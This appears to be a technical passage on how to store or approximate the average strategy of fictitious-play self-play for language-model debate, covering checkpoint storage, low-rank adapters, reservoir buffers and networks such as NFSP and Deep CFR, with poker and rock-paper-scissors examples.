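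Language models are far larger. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB, 350,000 times as much as a 400 KB poker network. Saving 300 checkpoints would take 42 TB, and saving 25,000 would take 3,500 TB. These figures include only the weights, which are enough for playing but not for resuming training exactly where it stopped. Recorded play takes much less space. At four bytes per token, a 1,000-token debate takes 4 KB, so a single checkpoint takes as much space as 35 million debates.

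Changing checkpoints also takes time, because the developer has to move 140 GB from disk to the processors. During training, only the opponent comes from the mixture. The developer can draw the opponents for a large batch of debates in advance, then group the debates by checkpoint before playing them. This does not affect the average, because only the order of the debates changes.

### Storing iterates as low-rank adapters

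Low-rank adapters can make each saved iterate much smaller. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ of the original model and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number that the developer chooses. The adapter has $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ parameters, while the full matrix has $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$.

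For example, a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has 67 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter for it has 262,144, or 0.4% as many. If a model has 80 layers and the developer adapts four such matrices in each, the adapters for one iterate take 168 MB. A thousand iterates then take 168 GB, plus 140 GB for the copy of the original model that they share. Both debaters can also use this copy, even with different checkpoints.

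Researchers already train language models in self-play with adapters. *EpiAgent* (2026), for instance, uses adapters to train a three-billion-parameter model on bargaining and Kuhn poker, a very small poker game.

An adapter and the frozen model together make up a complete policy, so the average of such policies is still exact. How much a developer has to load depends on the way training continues from round to round. If each round trains the same adapter further, the saved copy from round $t$ is enough to restore that iterate. If the developer merges the adapter into the model after each round and starts a new one, restoring the iterate takes all the adapters up to that point:

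$$W_t=W_0+\sum_{s=1}^{t}B_sA_s$$

The total storage is the same, but loading a late iterate takes longer.

Adapters may make the iterates worse, because a low rank limits how far training can change the model. Starting each round from the previous network can also cause problems. Brown and colleagues found that fine-tuning one regret network throughout training led to about 50% higher final exploitability than training a new network from scratch in every iteration. They suspected that the single network gets stuck in poor solutions as its training target changes. Saving full checkpoints instead of adapters doesn't remove this risk, because training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch in every round would be far too expensive.

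### Keeping only some of the checkpoints

A developer could also save space by deleting checkpoints. Steinberger tested this in Leduc poker by keeping a fixed-size random sample of the networks, maintained by reservoir sampling. Once training had produced more networks than the sample could hold, exploitability stopped falling steadily and began to level off and oscillate. This happened with samples of up to 1,000 networks, the largest he tried. The results are averages over three runs.

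Sampling error probably explains much of this. If a developer keeps $K$ randomly chosen networks, the payoff of their average against a given opponent differs from that of the full average by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. More training does not reduce this difference for fixed $K$. Random replacement also keeps changing the selection, so the stored average fluctuates even when the full average has nearly settled.

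In the rock-paper-scissors example, the full average after 90,000 rounds has an exploitability of 0.0044. A random selection of 1,000 of those rounds has an exploitability of about 0.05 on average, and a selection of 100 has about 0.17. Halving the sampling error requires keeping four times as many rounds.

Others are more optimistic about keeping a subset. Brown and colleagues, citing earlier work by Eric Jackson, write that it may still give strong play and low exploitability. Steinberger and colleagues allow a random subset in their algorithm. This is compatible with the Leduc result, because a subset can be good enough for poker against ordinary opponents and still prevent exploitability from falling below a certain level.

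Random deletion is also a wasteful way to save space. The 90,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors contain only three different strategies, so storing each once, with the number of rounds in which it occurred, preserves the average exactly. Neural networks are almost never identical, but some are similar. If a developer deletes a checkpoint and gives its weight $w$ to another whose payoff against every opponent is within $\delta$ of the deleted checkpoint's, the average's payoff changes by at most $w\delta$. Estimating $\delta$ is difficult because two debaters can perform equally well against known opponents but differently against a new one.

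Cloud and colleagues change fictitious play so that it stores fewer strategies. In each round, the algorithm first computes the usual best response to each player's average. Each player then assumes that the opponent will add this response to their average, and plays the best response to the result. Only this second response enters the average, so the first can be deleted at the end of the round. The algorithm has the same worst-case bound as fictitious play. In rock-paper-scissors, its exploitability falls like $1/t$ instead of $1/\sqrt t$, so reducing it to a tenth takes ten times as many rounds.

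Cloud and colleagues also compared the two algorithms on 1,000 random games with 30 moves for each player, allowing both the same number of best responses. After about 130 best responses, their algorithm had the better average in practically every game, although it had stored half as many strategies. With neural networks, their algorithm reached a final exploitability of 7.4 in a simple fighting game with a maximum reward of 20, compared with 10.6 for fictitious play, but there was essentially no difference in a game of collecting and comparing items. They estimated these values from how much each newly trained agent won against the earlier ones, so a stronger opponent might have won more.

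### How many checkpoints are enough

A theorem by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta from 2003 appears to promise that a small selection is enough. In a two-player game where each player has $n$ pure strategies and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, there is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player randomises equally over only

$$O\!\left(\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

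pure strategies, with repetitions allowed. Neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from it. The number of strategies required grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so a game with a million moves needs about twice as many as a game with a thousand.

The proof works by sampling, and the same reasoning applies to a random selection of checkpoints. Take one opponent strategy and draw $k$ checkpoints from the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability that their mean payoff against this opponent is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. With $n$ opponent strategies, the probability that the selection is off against at least one of them is at most $2n\,e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. If this is below 1, at least one selection of size $k$ is accurate against all of them, which requires

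$$k>\frac{\ln(2n)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With a million opponent strategies and an error of 0.05, this gives about 2,900 checkpoints.

In debate, the opponent's strategies are texts, and there are far more than a million. If the opponent writes one of the $10^{500}$ possible speeches of 100 tokens without seeing the other side's speech, the bound is about 230,000 checkpoints, more than a training run is likely to produce. If the opponent reads a 100-token speech before replying, a pure strategy must specify a reply to each of the $10^{500}$ possible speeches. There are then $(10^{500})^{10^{500}}$ pure strategies, and even the logarithm of that number has more than 500 digits.

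Debate may need fewer checkpoints than this, because the bound covers every possible opponent, including ones that no training method would find. If a developer considers only a million plausible opponents, the bound is again 2,900. But the developer must specify those opponents before drawing the selection. An opponent that trains against the selection can learn to exploit weaknesses that the full average does not have, and it may not be among the million.

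A developer can test whether deleting checkpoints matters by training an opponent against the reduced mixture and then playing it against the full one. The deleted checkpoints mattered if the opponent wins much more often against the reduced mixture. The developer has to keep all the checkpoints until the test is finished.

### Linear and uniform weights

With the linear weights of Single Deep CFR, about 75% of the draws come from the second half of training and only 1% from the first tenth. A developer can switch from uniform to linear weights by changing the draw probabilities, without changing the saved networks.

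Brown and colleagues compared both weightings in a large poker game. Linear weights converged moderately faster, but the final exploitability was similar. They did not prove a convergence rate for linear weights in their setting, where the algorithm explores only part of the game in each iteration. Their algorithm also weights the regrets by $t$, so the linear weights affect both how it learns and how it chooses a network for play.

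The same applies to fictitious play. If the final average uses linear weights, the opponents during training should come from a mixture with linear weights too, so that each best response is a reply to the average that the algorithm is building. Adding iterate $t$ then moves the average by a step of

$$\frac{t}{1+2+\dots+t}=\frac{2}{t+1}$$

instead of $1/t$. Leslie and Collins's generalisation of fictitious play allows such steps, because they shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit.

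Linear weights also make it safer to delete early checkpoints. If the deleted checkpoints account for a share $w$ of the draws, the average strategy's win probability against any opponent changes by at most $w$. Deleting the first tenth of the checkpoints changes it by at most about one percentage point with linear weights and ten with uniform weights. As training continues, the developer can delete more early checkpoints within the same limit, but the number that remain still grows.

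### One network with a policy index

A single network can also hold several policies if it receives an extra input that specifies which one to play. The player draws this input at random before the game and keeps it until the end, as she would with a separate checkpoint. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022), short for neural population learning, trains a network of this kind. The network's extra input lists the probabilities with which a policy meets each of the others as an opponent in training. For fictitious play, the third policy would have the input (½, ½, 0, …) because it trains equally against the first two.

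Liu and colleagues tested this version on rock-paper-scissors with six policies. The initial policy nearly always played rock, the next learned to play paper, and the later ones moved closer to the equilibrium. All six shared one set of weights, so adding a policy took almost no extra storage.

However, every policy in this network, including past ones, continues to train, and each update to the shared weights can change all of them. Liu and colleagues intend this so that a policy that was undertrained at first can still improve. They prove that the sequence settles if best responses are exact and policies train only against earlier ones. The second policy becomes a best response to the fixed first one, the third to a mixture of those two, and so on. Until then, a learner trains against an average that keeps changing, and the network cannot reproduce an old iterate without a saved copy of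 its weights.

Shared weights can make it easier to learn best responses. In a game where players collect rocks, papers and scissors on a grid, Liu and colleagues trained new agents against mixtures of four or seven skilled policies. Agents that started from random weights failed to find an effective reply despite long training, while agents that inherited part of the shared network succeeded. A shared network with up to eight policies also beat sets of eight policies trained separately, even when the separate training used twice as many updates.

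The number of policies is a bigger problem for fictitious play, which can need thousands of iterates. In the same grid game, the number of distinct policies levelled off at 12, however many the developers allowed. Liu and colleagues suggest that reliable new counter-strategies became too hard to find. Each policy in this test trained against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones, so the limit might differ under fictitious play, which weights them equally. Cloud and colleagues used 11 policies in their experiments with fictitious play and did not expect the method to support more than 100. For longer runs, they suggested training and storing the policies separately. Liu and colleagues note that a project on the video game StarCraft used a large collection of this kind, a league of almost a thousand agents.

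Zhang and colleagues describe a variant called Simplex-NeuPL, which also trains the network on randomly chosen mixtures of opponents. This makes the network more flexible against opponents of different strengths, but it doesn't address how to preserve old policies. A language model could receive the index as a short text in its prompt. This would take almost no storage, but later training could still change what the model does with an old index.

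### Self-play of language models against earlier checkpoints

Some self-play methods for language models do not use past checkpoints as opponents. In the algorithm from *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both sets tasks and solves them. The algorithm updates the model's weights every epoch and returns the final model. Because the model trains against its current iterate, Robinson's theorem does not apply to the final model.

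*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does use earlier checkpoints, though in a game other than debate. Opponents write answers that should resemble the reference answers in a dataset, and the model in training learns to tell the two apart. In each round, the opponents are the three most recent models, and each contributes the same number of answers. The training score compares the current model with each of these three. For each answer, the comparisons that separate it least well from the reference get the most weight.

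The result differs from the average strategy of fictitious play. The method draws opponents from a window of three rounds instead of the whole history, sets the weights in the score according to how hard each answer is to recognise, and returns only the newest model. The experiments lasted four rounds, so in the last round the window left out only the original model. After 300 rounds, the same window would leave out 297 of 300 models.

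Four rounds on a set of school mathematics problems raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 51.3% to 56.9%. A similar method that uses only the latest model reached 54.6%. When Li, Zhou and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, removing the earlier checkpoints reduced accuracy the most. This suggests that past checkpoints can make training more effective even without a true average. But accuracy on mathematics problems does not show whether an opponent could exploit the model, or whether training would cycle in a longer run.

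Windows of more than three models gave slightly worse results, which Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute to the weaker early checkpoints. But in debate, an early checkpoint that is weak overall may still use a trick that a later model has forgotten how to answer. Linear weights would keep such checkpoints in the mixture without using them often. After 300 rounds, the first 30 would together supply about 1% of the opponents.

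## Keeping a fair sample of past play in a reservoir buffer

A developer can store a record of how past iterates played instead of storing the iterates themselves. In poker, each entry is an information state and the move the player made there. In debate, an entry can be a whole transcript. If a long run produces more play than the memory can hold, a reservoir buffer keeps a uniform random sample of that play.

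### The algorithm and its proof

The standard method, which Vitter describes in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir* (1985) and attributes to Alan Waterman, works without knowing in advance how many entries will arrive. For a buffer with room for $K$ entries, it goes as follows:

1. Store the first $K$ entries.
2. When entry $n$ arrives, with $n>K$, accept it with probability $K/n$ and otherwise discard it.
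3. If the new entry is accepted, write it over one of the $K$ stored entries, picked uniformly at random.

The claim is that after $n$ arrivals, each of the $n$ entries is in the buffer with probability $K/n$. This is true for $n=K$, because the buffer then holds everything. Suppose it is true after $n-1$ arrivals, so that each earlier entry is present with probability $K/(n-1)$. Entry $n$ gets in with probability $K/n$, as the claim requires. An earlier entry disappears only if entry $n$ gets in and lands on its place, which has probability $\frac{K}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{K}=\frac1n$. The probability that an earlier entry is still there is therefore

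$$\frac{K}{n-1}\left(1-\frac1n\right)=\frac{K}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac Kn$$

By induction, the claim holds for every $n$. A similar induction shows that every possible set of $K$ entries is equally likely, so the buffer is a uniform random sample.

As the run goes on, a smaller share of new entries gets into the buffer. Vitter calculates that a buffer with room for $K$ entries takes in about $K\ln(N/t)$ new ones while the number of arrivals grows from $t$ to $N$. For example, a buffer with room for 1,000 debates takes in about 2,300 of the 90,000 that arrive as the total grows from 10,000 to 100,000.

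### Ten iterates in a buffer for 1,000 debates

Suppose ten iterates play 1,000 debates each and the buffer has room for 1,000. After the first round, it holds all the first iterate's debates. The second round replaces about half of them, and after round $t$ each iterate so far has about $1{,}000/t$ debates in the buffer. The newest iterate makes up about $1/t$ of the buffer, the same weight it would get in a running average stored in a table.

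After ten rounds, the buffer holds about 100 debates from each iterate. The exact number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1000\times0.1\times0.9\times\frac{10000-1000}{10000-1}}\approx 9$$

The fraction at the end is there because the buffer cannot hold the same debate twice. A developer who wants exactly 100 debates from each iterate can instead use quotas, deleting debates at random from every iterate's share after round $t$ until it holds $K/t$.

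A sliding window, which keeps the most recent $K$ entries, would hold nothing but the tenth iterate's debates. Exponential reservoir sampling is a compromise between the two. Osborne, Lall and Van Durme (2014), in *Exponential Reservoir Sampling for Streaming Language Models*, used it to model rapidly changing text such as Twitter posts in a fixed amount of memory. In the form that matters here, the chance of entering falls like $K/n$ until it reaches a minimum $p$, and then stays at $p$. With $p=0.25$, the three buffers would on average contain the following after ten rounds:

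| Iterate | Sliding window | Exponential reservoir | Plain reservoir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 56 each | 100 each |
| 5 | 0 | 63 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 81 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | 104 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 134 | 100 |
| 9 | 0 | 172 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 221 | 100 |

To see how fast old entries disappear, note that once the minimum applies, each arrival overwrites a given entry with probability $p/K$. The chance that the entry survives $m$ further arrivals is

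$$\left(1-\frac pK\right)^m\approx e^{-pm/K}$$

The exponential reservoir replaces half its old entries within about $0.69\,K/p$ arrivals. In the example, this is 2,800 debates, or a little under three rounds. After 50 rounds, the plain reservoir would still hold about 20 debates from the first iterate, while the exponential one would almost certainly hold none.

Linear weights also favour recent iterates, but the first half of training keeps a quarter of the total weight no matter how long the run is. With an exponential reservoir, that share shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

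### The buffer experiment in poker

Heinrich and Silver compared the three buffers in Leduc poker using their algorithm, Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP). Each agent plays an approximate best response in 10% of its games and its average-policy network in the rest. It records only the best-response games. If it recorded all games, 90% of new entries would come from the network's own approximation of the average.

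NFSP approached equilibrium with a plain reservoir of two million entries. Training diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a sliding window, and performance was noisy with exponential sampling.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, a window covering the last 50 rounds would contain only scissors at round 900. An opponent training against it would learn to play rock and could forget how to answer rock or paper, which it would no longer face. A larger window helps only until runs of a single move become longer than the window.

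Heinrich and Silver nevertheless used the exponential version in Limit Texas Hold'em, a much larger game, with a buffer of 30 million entries and a minimum replacement probability of 0.25. If the minimum works as described above, it takes effect when $K/n$ falls to 0.25, after 120 million recorded moves. Until then the buffer is an ordinary reservoir. Afterwards, half the old entries are replaced within 83 million further moves and nine-tenths within 276 million. In the long run the average entry is 120 million moves old, compared with 15 million in a sliding window of the same size.

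They chose these settings as the best of nine configurations they tried by hand, and did not report a separate comparison of buffers in this game. As support, they cite a test with exact tables that used a constant step size in the average update, which is roughly equivalent to exponential sampling. Exploitability in that test levelled off rather than diverging. In Limit Hold'em they measured winnings against other programs, not exploitability, so we can't tell from the result whether the forgotten strategies could have beaten the final one. The plain reservoir is the safer choice when the length of a run isn't known in advance.

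### When a fair sample gives the wrong average

A reservoir gives every arriving entry the same chance of being kept, so iterates that contribute more entries get more weight. If nine iterates contribute 1,000 debates each and the tenth contributes 3,000, the tenth gets a quarter of the buffer instead of a tenth. The training loss would not reveal this imbalance. It can happen if some rounds run longer because the learner takes more time to find a good response, or if a developer collects a fixed number of tokens per round. In the second case, an iterate whose debates are twice as long contributes half as many and gets half the weight.

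Labelling each entry with its round makes this easy to correct. If iterate $t$ offered the buffer $m_t$ debates and should have weight $w_t$, each of its entries needs a training weight proportional to $w_t/m_t$.

In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) use such labels to favour later iterates in poker and other games. Their reservoir stores the information state, the iteration number and the strategy's probabilities at that state, and they weight each entry by $(t/T)^2$ in training. About 88% of the weight then falls on the second half of the run. This makes the estimate noisier, because many entries have little weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, a million entries weighted this way carry about as much information as 560,000 equally weighted ones.

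The opponents can also distort the sample. Suppose an early iterate's opponents opened with statistics 10% of the time, and a late iterate's opponents did so 90% of the time. Nine out of ten recorded replies to statistics would then come from the late iterate. The true average weights both iterates equally after this opening, because neither chose it.

Deep CFR avoids this distortion by recording one player's strategy while the other player tries every available move. That is feasible in poker with three moves, but not in debate, where a move could be any possible speech. Xu and colleagues sample a single move at each decision, and acknowledge that their average is therefore also weighted by the other player's behaviour. In debate, a developer could have each finished iterate play a fixed number of recorded debates against the same set of opponents. These would have to be run in addition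 to the training debates, which would no longer serve as the record.

*RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another way for the weights to drift. It trains simulated humanoid robots to box, using a version of NFSP with a plain reservoir of one million entries per agent to keep the average from leaning towards recent iterations. With 4,096 simulations running in parallel, each making 50 decisions per second, the buffer fills in less than a minute of simulated boxing, so nearly all of the average depends on the replacement rule.

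In the original NFSP, an agent chooses between its best response and its average policy once per game. In the pseudocode for *RoboStriker*, the agent chooses again at every time step. The recorded best-response moves then come from situations reached by a mix of the two policies, so their frequencies no longer match the reach probabilities of the best response alone. The reservoir still samples fairly from the moves it receives, but it cannot make up for the missing games played entirely by the best response.

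Yin and colleagues report that their agent won 68.5% of bouts against one trained with uniformly drawn past policies and no average-policy network. They did not try other buffers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reservoir.

### What a finite buffer cannot guarantee

Even with correct weights, a buffer is only a sample. Steinberger addresses this limitation for Deep CFR's strategy buffer in Theorem 1. If the buffer has finite capacity, or if each iteration plays through the game only finitely many times, the buffer is not guaranteed to reflect the true average in every information state, even if every iterate is exactly right. A network that learned the buffer perfectly could therefore still represent the wrong strategy.

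The proof gives three ways for this to happen:

- **Missed situations.** If an iterate reaches an information state with probability $\rho$, then $M$ independent games miss it with probability $(1-\rho)^M$. This is never zero when $\rho<1$. With $\rho=1/10{,}000$ and 1,000 games, it is 90%.
- **Ratios that no count can match.** If one iterate reaches a state with probability $1/2$ and another with probability $1/\sqrt2$, their weights there should be in the ratio 1 to $\sqrt2$. The buffer holds whole numbers of entries, and no two whole numbers have this ratio.
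- **Too little room.** If the iterate can reach more information states than the buffer has places, some states have no entry.

The second problem is harmless in practice because 169 entries from one iterate and 239 from the other match the ratio to within 0.00002. Random sampling causes larger errors. If the average strategy makes a certain move half the time and the buffer holds 100 sampled moves from that state, the recorded share will typically be off by about five percentage points.

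The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not give the size of the error. Steinberger's experiments suggest where the error comes from. In a large poker game, the strategy buffers reached their capacity of 40 million entries by iteration 120. Drawing saved networks already beat Deep CFR by a sizable margin before the buffers had discarded anything. This early gap must have come from the limited number of games or from the network trained on the buffer, so a bigger buffer would not have closed it.

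### How many bytes a debate takes

An entry for debate can contain just the text or also the probabilities that the iterate gave to possible next tokens. The text records only the token drawn at each position, so the probabilities add information about what else the iterate might have written. Storing the probabilities takes little space in poker because there are only a few moves. Steinberger reports 25 GB for 40 million entries, or about 625 bytes each.

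The table's figures for a language model assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, debates of 1,000 tokens, four bytes per token ID and two bytes per probability.

| What the developer stores | One token | One debate | A million debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers only | 4 bytes | 4 KB | 4 GB |
| Also the 20 likeliest tokens, with probabilities | 124 bytes | 124 KB | 124 GB |
| Also all 100,000 probabilities | 200 KB | 200 MB | 200 TB |

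Storing the full token probabilities for a million debates takes as much space as 1,400 checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model. Keeping the checkpoints and recomputing the probabilities when needed would take less space. Storing only the 20 most likely tokens at each position takes less space than one checkpoint, but it leaves out unlikely tokens, including any that begin a rare line of argument.

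The buffer needs more storage if the average-policy network must also imitate the private reasoning. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per debate, the token numbers take 44 KB instead of 4 KB, or 44 GB for a million debates.

### Questions and arguments that the buffer misses

Plain transcripts are so small that a developer may not have to delete any. A run of 300 rounds with 10,000 debates each produces three million debates, which take up 12 GB when stored as token numbers. A complete archive is equivalent to a reservoir that never fills, and it removes the capacity problem in Steinberger's theorem. The problem of missed situations remains, because the archive contains only debates that took place.

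Small games don't have this difficulty. Leduc poker has 936 information states, so the million entries that Xu and colleagues allow would give more than 1,000 per state if spread evenly. In flop hold'em, a larger poker game, they use ten million entries for about 1.5 billion information states, so fewer than 1% of the states can have an entry. Their best agent still won an average of 11.6 chips per hand against five rule-based opponents, so a network can evidently fill many gaps by generalising from similar hands. But the rule-based opponents did not search for the gaps.

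Generalising may be harder in debate, where a good argument about one question can be useless for the next. If the three million debates are spread evenly over 100,000 questions, each question has 30 debates, from at most 30 of the 300 iterates. A network has to predict how the other iterates would have argued that question, using their debates on other questions.

A rare argument may be missing from the buffer altogether. Suppose one iterate learns a misleading argument that works on 1% of questions, and uses it in 1% of its debates on those questions. On average, 100 of its 10,000 debates are on suitable questions, and one contains the argument. There is a 37% chance that none does. If the developer keeps a reservoir of one million debates instead of the full archive, the chance that the argument is missing rises to 72%. An opponent training against a network that learned from this buffer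 might never practise replying to the argument.

Collecting about 100 examples of the argument would take 100 times as many debates, or 300 million. The transcripts would fit in 1.2 TB, the space of nine checkpoints, but the models would have to write 300 billion tokens. Generating that text and training a network on it would take too much compute long before the transcripts filled the disk.

A developer can use the space better by keeping debates on unusual questions at, say, ten times the normal rate and giving each a tenth of the normal weight in training. This leaves the average unchanged and makes it less noisy on those questions, but it helps only with recorded arguments. A saved checkpoint can debate questions that weren't in its training, so keeping even a few checkpoints alongside the transcripts lets the developer generate some of the missing debates later.

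## Training one network to imitate the average

A network trained on a record of past play can choose moves in situations that no recorded game reached by generalising from similar ones. It stays the size of one network however many iterates it imitates. Its strategy only approximates the average, and mistakes in the record and in the fit both carry over into its play.

### Two networks and two memories

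Heinrich and colleagues had already replaced the two exact steps of fictitious play with learning from sampled games: reinforcement learning for the best response and supervised learning for the average. Heinrich and Silver used neural networks for both steps in Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP). Each agent has an action-value network, which predicts the payoff that will follow each available move, and an average-policy network, which gives a probability for each move. Training repeats four steps:

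1. Before each game, the agent picks one of two policies. With probability 0.1 it plays its approximate best response, which chooses the move with the highest predicted payoff, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. With probability 0.9 it plays its average-policy network.
2. It stores every move and its outcome in a first memory, a sliding window of recent play. If it is playing its best response, it also stores the information state and the move in a second memory, the reservoir buffer.
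3. It trains the action-value network on the first memory. The learning method, Q-learning, can use moves from any policy, so games played by the average-policy network are useful here too.
4. It trains the average-policy network on the second memory, by raising the probability of the recorded moves.

With a mixing parameter of 0.1, each agent plays its best response in a tenth of its games and its average-policy network in the rest. If all agents always played their average-policy networks, each would learn a best response to its opponents' average policies but never play it, and so would have no examples of it to average. The best-response games supply these examples, and the agent records only those games. If it also recorded the others, a move that the average-policy network overrated would be recorded too often, and the next update would reinforce the error.

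As a result, each agent trains against a mixture of 90% average and 10% newest best response, whereas fictitious play prescribes training against the average alone. Heinrich and Silver justify this with a variant of fictitious play by Jeff Shamma and Gürdal Arslan, in which players respond to a short-term forecast of the opponent's average. The average moves toward the newest best response, so including some of that response in the mixture approximates the forecast. The forecast must not look too far ahead, and the agents stopped improving when the newest best response made up 50% of the mixture.

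When the parameter is 1, the average-policy network learns from the agents' play but never chooses their actions. Heinrich and Silver tried twelve settings of this version and reported the best. Neither the agents' current strategy nor the recorded average approached equilibrium, which they attribute to training data from a narrow and rapidly changing set of situations. Even an accurately recorded average can therefore fail to approach equilibrium if no agent trains against it.

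### Results in poker and Othello

In Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. Fictitious play with exact tables and exact best responses typically reaches that level after about 1,000 rounds. Larger networks did better. Brown and colleagues later ran NFSP with their own network design and got a substantially lower exploitability in the same game.

Heinrich and Silver played NFSP in Limit Texas Hold'em against the three best programs from a 2014 competition. It lost to all three, by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with margins of error of about 9. (The big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of a hand.) A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand, and expert humans win 40 to 60 against other players online. NFSP had learned from the cards and bets alone, without the hand-built simplifications of the game that its opponents used.

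NFSP has done worse in other games. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that NFSP needed more than 3,000 iterations in matching pennies, a game with two moves, while fictitious play needed 200. On a 4×4 Othello board, NFSP did not approach equilibrium at all. The paper attributes these results to the best-response network rather than the average-policy network, and its own version, which finds best responses by tree search, did converge. A poor result for NFSP alone is therefore not evidence against imitating the average.

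### Sampled and greedy play

The Limit Hold'em results are for a greedy version of the average strategy, which always chooses the most probable move. During training, this version lost about 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand to one of the three programs, while the network that sampled moves by their probabilities lost about 50. The newest best response mostly scored between −50 and 0, so against this opponent it sometimes did better than the average strategy.

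One likely reason for the gap is that sampling occasionally picks bad moves to which the network gives a small probability. Some of these moves are in the record because the agent stores its random exploratory moves along with the others. Choosing the most probable move avoids nearly all of the bad moves.

But the greedy version is a different strategy, and Robinson's theorem does not cover it. In the rock-paper-scissors example, scissors is the most common move after 900 rounds, so the greedy version always plays scissors. Its exploitability is 2, compared with 0.044 for the average. Testing against a fixed opponent that doesn't look for weaknesses would not reveal the difference.

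Developers often run language models greedily too, by setting the sampling temperature to zero. A debater that imitates the average would then make the same speech whenever it was given the same transcript, and an opponent could prepare for it. A temperature between zero and one also makes the debater more predictable, to a lesser degree, because it makes common moves more common and rare ones rarer.

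### Fitting the average once, at the end

Deep CFR, the poker algorithm of Brown and colleagues, trains its average-policy network only once. Its players update their regrets against the opponent's current strategy, so they don't need the average until training is over. The strategy buffer stores the full list of move probabilities at each recorded information state, with the iteration number $t$. The network $\Pi_\theta$ then minimises a weighted squared error:

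$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\,t\sum_a\big(\pi_t(a\mid x)-\Pi_\theta(a\mid x)\big)^2\Big]$$

The mean minimises squared error, so a perfect fit gives the weighted average of the recorded probabilities. In Steinberger's runs of Deep CFR, this final fit took 20,000 updates of 20,480 entries each, or about ten passes through a full buffer of 40 million.

Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind in flop hold'em, compared with 47 for NFSP, and beat NFSP by 43 thousandths of a big blind per hand in Limit Hold'em. The two algorithms also learn their iterates differently, so these results don't show that one final fit is better than continual training. A single fit does avoid the repeated refitting that fictitious play requires because it uses the average as an opponent in every round. Each refit can erase part of what the network had learned.

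### What the network learns from the record

NFSP trains its average-policy network with cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log\Pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ over the recorded moves. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. To see which strategy minimises it, suppose iterate $t$ plays a share $w_t$ of the recorded games. As before, $\rho_t(x)$ is the probability that the iterate's own moves lead to information state $x$. Let $\mu_t(x)$ be the probability that the opponent's moves and chance do their part in leading there. The expected loss per game is then

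$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{x}\sum_{a}\sum_t w_t\,\rho_t(x)\,\mu_t(x)\,\pi_t(a\mid x)\,\log\Pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

Collecting the terms for each information state gives its expected frequency $m(x)$ and the recorded share of each move there:

$$m(x)=\sum_t w_t\,\rho_t(x)\,\mu_t(x),\qquad \hat\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\rho_t(x)\,\mu_t(x)\,\pi_t(a\mid x)}{m(x)}$$

The loss can now be split into two parts:

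$$L(\theta)=\sum_x m(x)\Big[H\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\Pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how random the recorded moves are, and training can't change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined as $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible network plays $\hat\pi$ wherever the record has data.

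If every iterate faces the same opponent, $\mu_t(x)$ is the same for all $t$ and cancels from the fraction, leaving the reach-weighted average $\bar\pi$. The network therefore learns this average without anyone calculating reach probabilities.

*Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) derives the same loss by starting with the KL divergence from an agent's average past behaviour to its neural network, then dropping the part that doesn't depend on the neural network. In the paper's games, security teams chase an attacker through a road network. Four teams and 100 locations give 100 million possible joint moves, too many for a neural network to have one output for each, so the paper's network takes each legal move as an input and scores it. A language model solves the same problem by splitting a speech into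 tokens.

### When opponents change between iterates

In self-play, the opponents do change, so $\mu_t(x)$ no longer cancels, and the network learns the distorted proportions in the buffer.

Suppose opponents discover a misleading opening argument in round 21. They use it in half of their debates through round 30, and in 0.5% of them afterwards. Iterates 1 to 30 answer it badly and iterates 31 to 300 answer it well, so the true average answers it well 90% of the time. The developer records 10,000 debates per round between the newest iterates on each side. The record contains 50,000 bad answers from rounds 21 to 30 and 13,500 good ones from the 270 rounds after. A network that fits this record perfectly answers the argument well 21% of the time.

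The iterates learned the right answer, but opponents then stopped using the argument, so the record contains few examples of the answer. A larger buffer doesn't help, because the proportions are wrong before any entry is deleted. An opponent who used the argument again would win far more often against the network than against the average it should imitate.

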